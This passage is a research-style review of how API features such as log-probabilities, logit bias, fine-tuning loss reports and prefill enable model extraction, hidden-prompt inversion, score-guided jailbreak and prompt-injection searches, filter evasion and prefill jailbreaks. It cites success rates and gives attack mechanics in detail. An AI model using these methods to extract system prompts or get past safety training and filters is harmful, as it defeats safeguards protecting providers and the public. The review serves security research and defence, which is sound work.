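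A competitor would learn a little about how OpenAI runs its models, which the researchers consider a minor leak. The move to BF16 may reflect cheaper training and serving on newer graphics processors that support the format directly. The leak may be more useful to an auditor, because a change in the detected format would reveal that a provider had switched a model to lower precision without telling customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a broader test that tracks the average log-probability of each token in one-token answers and can detect small changes of any kind.

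The attack needs several log-probabilities from the same position in an answer, but no special settings. It fails on Cohere's API, which reports a log-probability only for the token the model chose. Adding random noise to the reported values also defeats it. Noise of about 0.01 would change a reported probability by only about 1%, but it is larger than the BF16 step for four of the five numbers in the example.

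### How much a top-K list hides

A list of 20 entries omits almost all of a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (May 2026), Nie, Zhu and colleagues calculated how much uncertainty this leaves about the full distribution. They measured the total variation distance between the two most different complete distributions that match the visible entries. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

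Suppose that the restaurant classifier can write ten tokens instead of three, and that the API shows the top 2. If it shows only relative scores of 3 and 2, each of the eight hidden tokens could have any score up to 2. At one extreme, the hidden tokens have no probability at all. At the other, all eight have a score of 2, and their combined probability is

8e² / (e³ + e² + 8e²) = 68.3%

The true distribution could be either of these or anything in between, so the uncertainty is 68.3%. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the general formula is

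U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

where τ is the lowest visible score and Z is the sum of e raised to each visible score.

If the API instead returns calibrated log-probabilities, here −0.349 and −1.349, the caller knows the exact probabilities of the two visible tokens, which total about 96.5%. The eight hidden tokens share the remaining 3.5%. The caller can't tell how, but any two possible distributions differ by at most 3.5%. With the original three tokens there would be no uncertainty, because the one hidden token would have to hold the entire remainder.

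Nie and colleagues measured both quantities on a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model they trained on mathematics problems. With the top 20 tokens visible, the average uncertainty was 90.8% for relative scores and 17.6% for calibrated log-probabilities. OpenAI's lists contain log-probabilities, so the 17.6% figure is the relevant one for them.

These limits apply to each list of log-probabilities on its own. A caller who can set logit bias can also get log-probabilities for tokens outside the list, and the outputs for different prompts are related because the last layer has low rank.

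A close match to the probabilities also doesn't guarantee a good copy. Nie and colleagues trained copies of the mathematics model from the same starting point and measured how much of its improvement each one gained. Copies gained 12% when trained on top-K lists for mathematics questions, 56% when trained on complete distributions, and 96% when trained on 2,000 solutions written by the original model. On a coding task, copies gained 46% from top-K lists, 44% from complete distributions, and all of the improvement from written answers. Shortening the list can slow some forms of copying, but it does little against an attacker who collects text.

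### Recovering a hidden prompt from one distribution

The log-probabilities an API doesn't return can also carry more information than the total probability of those tokens suggests. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Inversion* that much of what a distribution reveals about the prompt is in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

Researchers replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. When the changed word was far back in the text, a standard measure that gives most weight to likely tokens showed almost no difference, but many of the bits in the stored probabilities still changed. The next-token distribution therefore contains traces of earlier words that hardly affect the next token.

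The researchers trained a second model, called an inverter, to reconstruct a prompt from the target model's next-token probabilities. They used 2.33 million user and system prompts for training and targeted the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They split the logarithms of each distribution's 32,000 probabilities into 42 blocks and fed the blocks to T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters, as if each were a word.

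On prompts held out from training, the inverters recovered 26.6% exactly for the base model and 23.4% for the chat model. Token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of the original tokens recovered, was 78% and 76%, so even the inexact attempts overlapped heavily with the original prompts on average. One inverter turned a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize into a question about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. In a test with names and other private details inserted into prompts, the inverters recovered 76% to 87% of countries but less than 2% of surnames.

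The main alternative was to ask the model to repeat its prompt. For the base model, the best of 20 requests recovered 36.5% of prompts exactly, more than the inverter. But the researchers picked that request after seeing the results, and the average across all 20 was 5.4%. For the chat model, which they instructed not to disclose the prompt, no request recovered any prompt exactly. GPT-4 also recovered none when given the most likely tokens and a few worked examples.

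The inverter needs nearly the whole distribution. In a smaller version of the experiment, token F1 fell from 60% with all the probabilities to 39% with the top 1,000, even though those 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average and would leave only about 2% uncertainty by Nie and colleagues' measure. With the top 10, F1 was 17%, no better than with the single most likely token, so a list of 20 from a single position gives this attack very little.

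An attacker therefore needs an API that either returns every probability or accepts logit bias. With logit bias, the attacker can recover each token's probability by binary search, even if the API returns only text. The service must also keep the hidden prompt in place while accepting these settings, which is uncommon in finished applications.

The inverter trained on the 7B chat model transferred only partly to larger models in the same family. Its token F1 fell from 76% on the 7B model to 44% on the 13B chat model and 43% on the 70B chat model.

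### Following the answer for several steps

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, June 2025) reduced the amount of data needed for each distribution so that more distributions could be examined. This helps because some parts of a prompt affect the probabilities only later in the answer. If a prompt asks about two subjects, for instance, the answer may contain little about the second until it has covered the first.

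The last layer has low rank, so the attacker needs the log-probabilities of only about as many tokens as the hidden dimension, measured relative to one reference token. The attacker doesn't need to know the last layer, because the inverter learns to use the compressed values directly. The researchers randomly chose 100 more tokens than the hidden dimension, in case some carried duplicate information.

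They estimate that this would take about 4,600 log-probabilities per step for GPT-3.5 Turbo, instead of 100,277. An attacker could follow an answer for 21 steps using fewer log-probabilities than Morris and colleagues' method needs for one step.

The researchers trained T5-base on the same collection of prompts, recording the compressed probabilities while the target model wrote its answers. The table shows the share of hidden prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat. It includes, for comparison, a text-only method from *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024). The general prompts resemble the training data, while the coding and conversation prompts come from other collections.

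| Method | What the attacker collects | General | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best request to repeat the prompt | One text answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Morris and colleagues | All probabilities, one step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov | 64 text answers | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Compressed probabilities, one step | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
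| Same, trained and tested on 16 steps | Compressed probabilities, 16 steps | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| Same, trained on 32 steps and tested on 64 | Compressed probabilities, 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

Morris and colleagues' results in the table come from a version tuned for this target. Their standard version recovered 17.0%, 2.5% and 2.0%, close to the one-step results of Nazir and colleagues. This suggests that the compression loses little or nothing and that the improvement comes from the extra steps. An inverter trained on 16 steps recovered 23.4% of coding prompts when given 16 steps and 56.7% when given 32.

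System prompts were much harder to recover. Token F1 was 38% and 34% on two collections of system prompts, and rose to 51% and 44% after further training on 50 examples from each. The researchers attribute the difficulty to training that discourages models from disclosing their system prompts. The newer Llama 3 Instruct was also harder to invert than Llama 2 Chat, with about a third of its general prompts recovered exactly.

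For a model like Llama 2 7B, the attack needs the log-probabilities of about 4,200 chosen tokens at each step. Nazir and colleagues write that OpenAI's API allowed this through logit bias, greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) and the log-probability of the top token. Because the compressed values are only differences between tokens, the text output and logit bias could be enough without log-probabilities. If the bias applies to the whole answer, the caller also needs a way to fix the earlier tokens, such as prefill.

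Training the inverter is a bigger obstacle with a closed model. Two million prompts, 16 steps and 4,600 values per step come to about 150 billion log-probabilities, far more than an attacker could plausibly collect through logit bias. An attacker would avoid this by training the inverter on an open model and transferring it to the closed one. To transfer the inverter between models with different vocabularies, the researchers used the tokens they share to find an internal vector of the open model that would give log-probabilities similar to the closed model's. They then gave the inverter the output that this vector would produce.

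An inverter trained on Llama 2 7B Chat transferred poorly to other models, reaching a token F1 of 47% on Llama 2 13B and 38% on Mistral 7B Instruct, where the text-only method reached 61%. The researchers suspect that their inverter learns probability patterns specific to one model, whereas a text-based inverter has to rely on more general clues.

### What probabilities add to the text

Morris and colleagues expected one probability distribution to reveal more about a prompt than one text answer would. An inverter they trained on a single text answer per prompt recovered no prompts exactly, while the inverter that used probabilities recovered 23.4% exactly.

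Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov closed most of that gap by collecting more text. Their method, output2prompt, samples 64 short answers to the same prompt at a high temperature and gives them all to T5-base. Small differences between the answers provide clues that a single answer lacks. Training took 30,000 prompts and three passes over the data, instead of 2.33 million prompts and 100 passes. For the Llama 2 base model, output2prompt recovered 41.0% of prompts exactly, compared with the 26.6% that Morris and colleagues achieved with probabilities. Performance barely improved beyond 64 answers.

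They suggest that many answers together contain more information than a single distribution, and that a model already trained on text learns more easily from text than from lists of numbers. The second explanation fits the results in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which gave the methods the same training prompts, 15,000 from each of eight collections. Output2prompt recovered 4.0% of user prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 0.05% for the inverter that used a single distribution. The advantage of probabilities in the earlier test evidently depended on a very large training set.

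Ye and colleagues' own method recovered 10.4%. It trains a component that converts answers into input for the target model, then uses that model to generate the prompt. It needs no log-probabilities or logit bias from the service that produced the answers, but it needs the model's weights, so it works only against services that run open models.

Text-only methods can also target system prompts without suspicious requests. Against GPT-3.5, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used four ordinary requests, including one for 16 sentences describing the assistant and one for 16 example questions. Cloning an application rarely requires an exact copy of its system prompt. Ye and colleagues' method recovered 0.4% of system prompts exactly, but scored 94% on a measure that used GPT-4o to approximate human judgments of similarity.

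Probabilities seem to help most when an attacker can collect them over many steps. Nazir and colleagues recovered 51.1% of general prompts this way, compared with 21.1% for output2prompt. The gap overstates the value of the probabilities alone, because their inverter trained on far more prompts. Longer answers also tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt, which an attacker could see from the text without probabilities. In one example, the word "afraid" in a hidden prompt became recoverable when the model wrote "fear". Other words became recoverable without any matching word in the answer, so the probabilities probably do add information beyond the text.

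Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, report better results from a single text answer. They had the target model generate text starting from every token in its vocabulary, reversed the token order, and trained a new model to predict each preceding token. After further training on 400 prompts and their answers, this model could write backwards from an answer into the prompt. On a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 chat model, it scored 64.8% on exact match, compared with 25.4% for the best version of output2prompt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, it scored 17%.

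Those scores are hard to compare with the others. Token F1 on the same Qwen3 test was 63.6%, slightly lower than exact match. Under the usual definitions it can't be lower, because a perfectly recovered prompt scores 100% on both, so the "exact match" figure may count something other than whole prompts. The method also lost most of its exact accuracy on answers from GPT-4o, though the reconstructed prompts were still similar in meaning to the originals.

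Returning text without probabilities and setting the temperature to zero does not fully protect a hidden prompt, because some later text-only methods can work from a single answer. This contradicts Morris and colleagues' conclusion that these settings were the only foolproof protection. Making answers more random does not help much either. When Ye and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.5 to 2, their method's exact recovery rate fell only from 6.9% to 4.6%. Adding noise inside the model's first layer hindered recovery more, but even the best compromise they found lowered the model's score on its ordinary task by about 8%.

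## Log-probabilities as a score in the search for jailbreaks

Most failed jailbreak attempts produce the same short refusal. If the API also returns log-probabilities, the attacker can see how close the model came to complying.

Suppose a model refuses two slightly different versions of a forbidden request in exactly the same words. Only the probability of a compliant opening word differs:

| Attempt | What the caller reads | Probability of a compliant opening | Log-probability |
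|---|---|---|---|
| First | A refusal | 0.02% | −8.5 |
| Second | The same refusal | 0.3% | −5.8 |

The second version is 15 times as likely to get a compliant opening. An attacker who saw only text might have to send each version 1,000 times to notice the difference, because the second would produce about three compliant openings and the first usually none. An attacker who can see log-probabilities needs only one request for each version.

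The attacker can therefore make progress through changes that are each too small to affect the visible answer, as in the score-based attacks on image classifiers. If each useful change adds 0.2 to the log-probability of a compliant opening, 39 of them raise its probability from 0.02% to about 49%. The score is imperfect because a model can begin by complying and then refuse.

### Random search on the models of 2024

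In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) tested this idea on leading models of the time. They placed each harmful request in a handwritten template that discouraged refusals and added a string of tokens. Their program changed a few of those tokens at random and kept the change if it made a compliant first word more likely. For difficult requests, the program could start from a string that had worked on an easier one.

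They used 50 harmful requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave the answer 10 out of 10.

| Model | Template alone | Template and search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 100% |
| R2D2, an open model trained to resist a similar attack | 8% | 12% |

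The search did not always make up for a poor template. The standard template never worked on GPT-4o, and adding the search barely helped, so the table gives results for a template written for that model. On R2D2, a different template raised the success rate to 90% without the search and 100% with it.

OpenAI's restrictions did little to stop this attack. The API returned only the top 20 log-probabilities, but a suitable template could usually bring the compliant word into that list. OpenAI's March 2024 change did not affect it either, because the search never used logit bias. The GPT-4o version in the table is from after that change, in May 2024.

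Unstable log-probabilities were a bigger problem for the attackers. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same request 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, and the log-probabilities still varied. If they vary by more than 0.2 in the example above, the attacker can easily mistake random variation for progress.

OpenAI's March 2024 change hindered attacks that needed to score a whole sentence. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) tried to make a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write 574 harmful strings word for word. They scored each prompt by the total log-probability of the target string's tokens. Many of those tokens would not appear in a top-5 list, so the researchers used logit bias to reveal their log-probabilities. They succeeded on 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each, and on 86.0% for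 at most 20 cents. About 28% needed no search, because the starting prompt already produced the string. After the change, an attacker could still find the missing values by binary search, but Hayase and colleagues expected this to cost far more.

Withholding log-probabilities did not always protect a model, because attackers could reuse strings found with another company's model. Anthropic did not return log-probabilities for Claude, so Andriushchenko and colleagues tried strings they had found using GPT-4's. These worked on 100% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet, 98% to Claude 3 Haiku and 96% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked on none to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus, so the researchers relied on prefill for those models.

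### What researchers can test in 2026

Newer restrictions on log-probabilities prevent attackers from running this search directly on most leading models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lists of log-probabilities shrank to 5 entries in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that the newest models in several other families return none. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained usable lists from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the other closed services it tried either rejected the request or returned nothing usable. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) attacked three recent Claude models using only their text output. One of its methods replaced the missing log-probabilities with another language model's scores of the attempts.

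This may be why *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) still tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old models. The attack uses a small scoring model, trained to recognize the kind of answer a safety-trained Llama model gives to harmful requests, and reverses its score. At each step of an answer, the attack looks at the most likely next tokens and favours those that get a less safe score. The log-probabilities supply these candidate tokens, whereas in random search they measure the success of a whole prompt.

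The researchers used the scoring model derived from Llama against OpenAI's models. On two standard sets of harmful requests, they compared their attack with GCG, an older method that adds an optimized string to the request.

| Model | Requests | GCG | Reward Stealing Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AdvBench | 52.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | HarmBench | 35.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 10.2% | 18.7% |
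| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 8.5% | 15.5% |

These rates probably overstate the harm, because any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, even if it was useless. A GPT judge also rated severity from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o averaged only 1.21 on AdvBench. The paper reports an average of 2.39 for GPT-4o on HarmBench, which is hard to reconcile with the success rate. If the 84.5% of answers counted as refusals each scored 1, the overall average could not exceed 1.62, even if every other answer scored 5.

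Even if the GPT-4o results are accurate, they are much weaker than those from random search in 2024, although the two papers used different judges and sets of requests. The results are also poor evidence about models released in 2026, because most of those models do not return the list of log-probabilities that the attack needs.

According to *JevBreak* (2026), OpenAI's Decisions API, one of its newer interfaces, returns a calibrated probability for every option, to two decimal places. *JevBreak* used this API to attack gpt-6-luna, trying to change the model's decisions about records rather than obtain forbidden text. The ordinary chat interface returned no option probabilities, so *JevBreak* requested each answer nine times there and counted the results. This took nine times as many calls and measured probabilities only in steps of one-ninth. *S1-Evo* (2026) also uses the probabilities that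 decision models return, comparing the probability of the attacker's preferred option with that of its strongest rival.

Probabilities rounded to two decimal places would not help with the refusals in the first example, since 0.02% and 0.3% both round to 0.00. They are more useful when a model chooses among a few options with higher probabilities.

### Loss values from Google's fine-tuning service

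A provider that hides log-probabilities in one product can still reveal similar numbers in another. Fine-tuning services let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples, each with an input and a desired answer. These services report the training loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired answer. A lower loss generally means the model was already more likely to give that answer.

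Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, used the loss reported by Google's fine-tuning service as a substitute for the missing log-probability. They set the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, so close to zero that the model stayed almost the same. The loss correlated almost perfectly with the log-probability for long answers but was a rougher guide for short ones, because it also included an unknown amount that depended on the input.

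Google's service shuffled the examples before reporting their losses, but always used the same shuffle for a given number of examples. The researchers could therefore work out most of the order once and reuse it.

They used the losses for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, but both searches look for small changes that make a chosen answer more likely. To check whether the losses helped, they repeated the search with random numbers in place of the losses. The table shows results for 40 test cases.

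| Model | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

A search using random numbers instead of losses produced nearly half of the improvement. The reported rate used the best version found for each case, so trying many random variations helped by itself. Using the losses added a further 21 percentage points or so on each model. On the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Gemini 1.0 Pro attacks found with losses succeeded 86.5% of the time and those found with random numbers 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

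Google did not charge for fine-tuning, so all the attacks together cost less than $10, but each case took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google blocked very small learning rates and required at least four examples in each training batch. Customers still receive losses but can no longer match one to a single example. Labunets and colleagues warn that limits like these can hurt developers who adjust the same settings for ordinary reasons. The researchers also found that some other companies' settings did not rule out a similar attack, though they did not try one.

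### Using the model's own judgement as the score

An attacker can also get a signal from the model's text by asking it to judge the attempts. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes attacks on a model's answers that ask the model how confident it is and use the reply as a score. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, found such ratings too coarse. When they asked an open model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, it mostly answered 0, 5 or 95, so small improvements did not show up in the score.

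Asking the target model to compare inputs worked better. The researchers showed it two versions of an input, asked which was closer to the attacker's goal, and kept the one it picked. They tested this on 50 harmful requests, with at most 200 queries for each, and also ran the 2024 search where log-probabilities were available.

| Model | Before the search | Search with log-probabilities | Search with text comparisons |
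|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | Not available | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% |

On GPT-4.1 mini, the text comparisons worked better than the log-probabilities and needed only 4.9 queries on average. Zhang, Ding and colleagues suggest that pushing directly for an agreeable first word may trigger the model's defences, while a request to compare two texts looks harmless. For prompt injection on GPT-4o, the two signals were about equally effective, at 76.8% with log-probabilities and 75.0% with text.

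This method works only if the model agrees to make the comparisons. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to make them for jailbreaks, which left the attacker with no signal. The paper suggests training other models to refuse too, and watching for long runs of similar requests. It also argues that more capable models are easier to attack because they make better comparisons. Its image tests on Qwen models support this, with attack success rising from 5.3% on the smallest model to 47.4% on the largest. The jailbreak results for Claude are evidence against it, since the newer model resisted more often.

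### How much hiding the score helps when filters are in place

Many providers now supplement the model's own refusals with a separate classifier, which checks the request before the model answers or the answer before the caller sees it. The model's log-probabilities show how likely the model is to comply, but not whether the classifier will block the request or the answer. For example, the classifier could block a request before it reaches the model, even if the model would have a 99% chance of starting with a compliant reply.

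Hiding the model's log-probabilities adds little protection where a filter is the main barrier. Attackers lose a convenient way to get past the model's own refusals, but on some models they can use text comparisons instead. A provider has more reason to hide the filter's score. Hayase and colleagues used query-based search to get past OpenAI's separate moderation model nearly every time, without a similar model to practise on.

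Hiding the filter's score does not prevent a search for jailbreaks, but it makes the search much easier to notice. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeated filters from Anthropic and OpenAI that revealed only whether they had flagged a request. The attack took 660,000 to 800,000 queries and caused so many flags that an ordinary account would probably have been banned. That protection depends on the provider counting flags across requests, because a filter that judges each request separately does not detect that the requests are part of a long search.

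## Prefill and its removal from Claude

Attackers run the searches in the previous section to make a compliant first word more likely. A caller with access to prefill can skip the search and write the first words of the answer, which the model then continues. Anthropic recommended the feature to developers building on Claude, then withdrew it from new models in February 2026.

### How a prefill gets past a refusal

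A chat model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each turn begins and ends. Normally the server adds the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model writes everything after it. With prefill, the server puts the caller's words after that marker and leaves the turn open. Nothing separates those words from the model's own, so they affect the next token as if the model had written them.

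Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, express this as a conditional probability. Let x be the request and y₁, y₂ and so on the tokens of the answer. Ordinarily the model draws token t from

P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1))

which is the probability of each possible token given the request and the answer so far. If the caller fixes the first k tokens as ŷ₁, …, ŷ_k, the first token that the model draws for itself comes from

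P(y_(k+1) | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷ_k)

The model never draws the first k tokens, which is where a refusal would normally begin.

In the example from the previous section, a model gives a forbidden request a compliant opening 0.02% of the time. Suppose it answers in full after 60% of those openings. The chance of getting a full answer this way is 0.02% × 60%, which is 0.012%, or about one in 8,300 requests. A prefill raises the chance of a compliant opening to 100%, so the chance of a full answer becomes 60%. A search with log-probabilities also raises the chance of a compliant opening, but only gradually.

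The second factor is high because language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) point out in *Sockpuppetting* that a model first learns to continue any text coherently and only later learns to refuse. Even if a model would most likely refuse a harmful request, the most likely continuation of a reply that begins by agreeing to help is plausibly the help itself.

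Qi, Panda and colleagues reported in 2025 that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a model's answer, although it could also teach a model to stop partway through. Citing that work, Struppek and colleagues explain that prefill is so effective because the caller overwrites the part of the answer that this training affects most.

Small changes to the opening also affect whether the attack works. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested three versions of a simple opening, which differed mainly in formatting, on 100 harmful requests. The share of requests on which at least one version worked was 22% for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B, up to 38 percentage points higher than with the standard version alone. A provider that tried to block prefill attacks with a list of known phrases would therefore probably miss many.

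Prefill was especially useful against Claude because its API provided neither log-probabilities nor logit bias. In 2024, prefill helped Andriushchenko and colleagues jailbreak the whole Claude family, including the two models that had resisted attack strings transferred from GPT-4.

### The FAR.AI study of downloadable models

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, published the largest study so far of prefill attacks. It covers 50 models with downloadable weights and 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

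The researchers defined 23 strategies for writing an opening and prepared five versions of each, which gave 115 prefills per request. A publicly available model without safety training wrote most of them, so an attacker would need little skill to do the same.

Two other models judged the answers. One scored from 0 to 5 how much an answer would help someone cause harm, and the other labelled it harmful or not. An attack counted as successful only if the first judge gave the answer at least 4 and the second labelled it harmful. Neither judge received the prefill, so the attacker's own words could not count towards success.

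Because a model might comply once by luck in 115 attempts, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, so prefill could raise that rate by at most 17 percentage points. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the two Qwen3-Next models refused much more reliably.

Prefill overcame most of that resistance. Among six large recent models, the best single strategy worked on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of those to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-Next Instruct. At least one of the 23 strategies got a harmful answer to nearly all requests to these five models and to 75% of those to the sixth, Qwen3-Next Thinking. These figures assume that an attacker can tell which of up to 115 answers is useful, which may be hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

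Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family. The type of opening mattered more than model size. Across the six models, a generic agreement to help worked on an average of 19.6% of requests, and an agreement that named the topic worked on 47.1%. The best strategy, which imitated an internal system message, averaged 73.7%.

### Why some reasoning models resisted

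An attacker can prefill either the reasoning or the answer of a reasoning model. The researchers usually prefilled the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and several others then typically wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because the harmful material was usually well organized, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. On a hosted service that withholds the reasoning, the caller would see only the refusal.

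GPT-OSS, OpenAI's downloadable model, usually recovered during its reasoning and refused. But leaving the reasoning empty and prefilling the answer removed almost all of that resistance. The researchers also wrote prefills that imitated how a particular model reasons about safety.

| Model | Prefill | Best single strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | General, in the reasoning | Not reported | 25% |
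| GPT-OSS 120B | General, in the answer, with empty reasoning | 92.2% | At least 99% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Tailored to the model | 92.2% | – |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | General, in the reasoning | 32.4% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Tailored to the model | 54.8% | – |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Tailored, with reasoning cut short | 83.8% | – |

The results for GPT-OSS suggest that much of its resistance comes from the reasoning step. A model that reasons about the request after the prefill has another chance to refuse. This reasoning was harder to prevent in the Qwen3-Next models because they usually continued it even when the researchers inserted the marker that should have ended it.

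Skipping the reasoning also made GPT-OSS less capable. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems started at 96.2%, and almost every general strategy lowered it by 10 to 54 percentage points. The tailored prefill, which kept the reasoning, lowered it by only 4.8 points. The Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy with most strategies. A loss of accuracy may not matter to an attacker who wants facts, but it would matter to one who needs the model to solve a difficult problem.

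Most of the study's harmful requests were general questions that required little reasoning, so its results are weaker evidence about difficult problems than about factual questions. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required experts in sensitive fields. They expect most of the answers to be largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

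### What developers used prefill for

Prefill is useful to developers for the same reason it is useful to attackers. If an answer already begins with an opening brace, the most likely continuation is JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the Claude 3.5 period, recommended this method for getting JSON without an introductory sentence. It also suggested starting the answer with a character's name to keep Claude in a role during a long conversation.

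If an answer stopped at the length limit, developers could also send it back as a prefill, and Claude would continue from the last word. Some used prefill to insert reminders into long conversations. Others used it to get past unnecessary refusals, for example when Claude mistook a harmless request for a dangerous one. This last use is technically the same as a jailbreak except that the request didn't deserve a refusal, so it is hard for a provider to allow one and block the other.

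### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, does not support prefill, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. If the last message in a request belongs to the assistant, the API now returns an error instead of continuing the message. The same is true for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and later models, including, according to Anthropic's migration guide, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

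Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells developers that its models now follow instructions well enough to make prefill unnecessary for most of its former uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 calls prefill "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". The card mentions this misuse immediately after prefill's removal from the API but does not explicitly give it as the reason. It is reasonable to infer that security was a motive, but a developer who read only the prompting guide would not learn of it.

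Anthropic may also have had a technical reason for removing prefill. It had already excluded prefill from extended thinking, in which Claude reasons before it answers, and developers cannot turn thinking off on several of its newest models. This cannot fully explain the removal in February, because Opus 4.6 could still answer without thinking.

The change left a weaker version of the attack available. A caller can still invent earlier turns in which Claude appears to have helped with harmful requests, then add a new request. Anthropic calls this full-turn prefill, and calls the version it removed partial-turn prefill. The difference is visible in the conditional probability. With a false history h, the model draws its first token from

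P(y₁ | h, x)

The history may make compliance more likely, but the model still generates the first token of its new answer, so it can begin with a refusal. In Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable to full-turn prefill than Opus 4.5, and Anthropic reports that it was less vulnerable than other models. Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable, however, and Anthropic later also restricted some edits to earlier turns.

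Outside safety researchers lost access to partial-turn prefill, but Anthropic kept it for its own automated auditor, a model that probes Claude for bad behaviour before release. Anthropic found that prefill still helped somewhat to get Claude to describe itself. It instructed the model that scored the tests not to count most behaviour that followed a partial-turn prefill, because customers could no longer cause that behaviour.

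### What structured outputs replace

Anthropic's main replacement for prefill is structured outputs, which left beta on January 29, 2026, a week before the release of Opus 4.6. The developer sends a schema, a formal description of the fields an answer must contain, and the API returns valid JSON that matches it. For the restaurant classifier, the schema could define a single field that accepts only "positive", "mixed" or "negative".

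A schema is better than prefill for getting JSON because it governs the whole answer. A prefilled opening brace makes JSON likely, but the model can still omit a field, invent a fourth label or add a comment at the end. A schema also gives the caller much less influence over refusals than a freely written opening sentence does, because it is meant to set the answer's form.

Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists JSON schemas as the only supported type, so developers who used prefill to get XML or YAML must rely on instructions or convert the JSON themselves. Schemas cannot set a maximum text length or a numeric range. AWS warns that requesting both structured outputs and citations to source documents from a Claude model returns an error.

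For the other uses of prefill, Anthropic mostly recommends changing the prompt:

| Former use of prefill | Suggested replacement | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing JSON or a fixed set of labels | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only certain values | Little |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction to answer directly, with leftover text removed afterwards | Certainty about the first words |
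| Keeping a role or refreshing context | A role in the system prompt, and reminders in the user's messages | Control over the start of each answer |
| Continuing a cut-off answer | A user message that quotes the end of the answer and asks Claude to continue | An exact join between the two parts |
| Avoiding an unnecessary refusal | A clearer request | A way to override the refusal |

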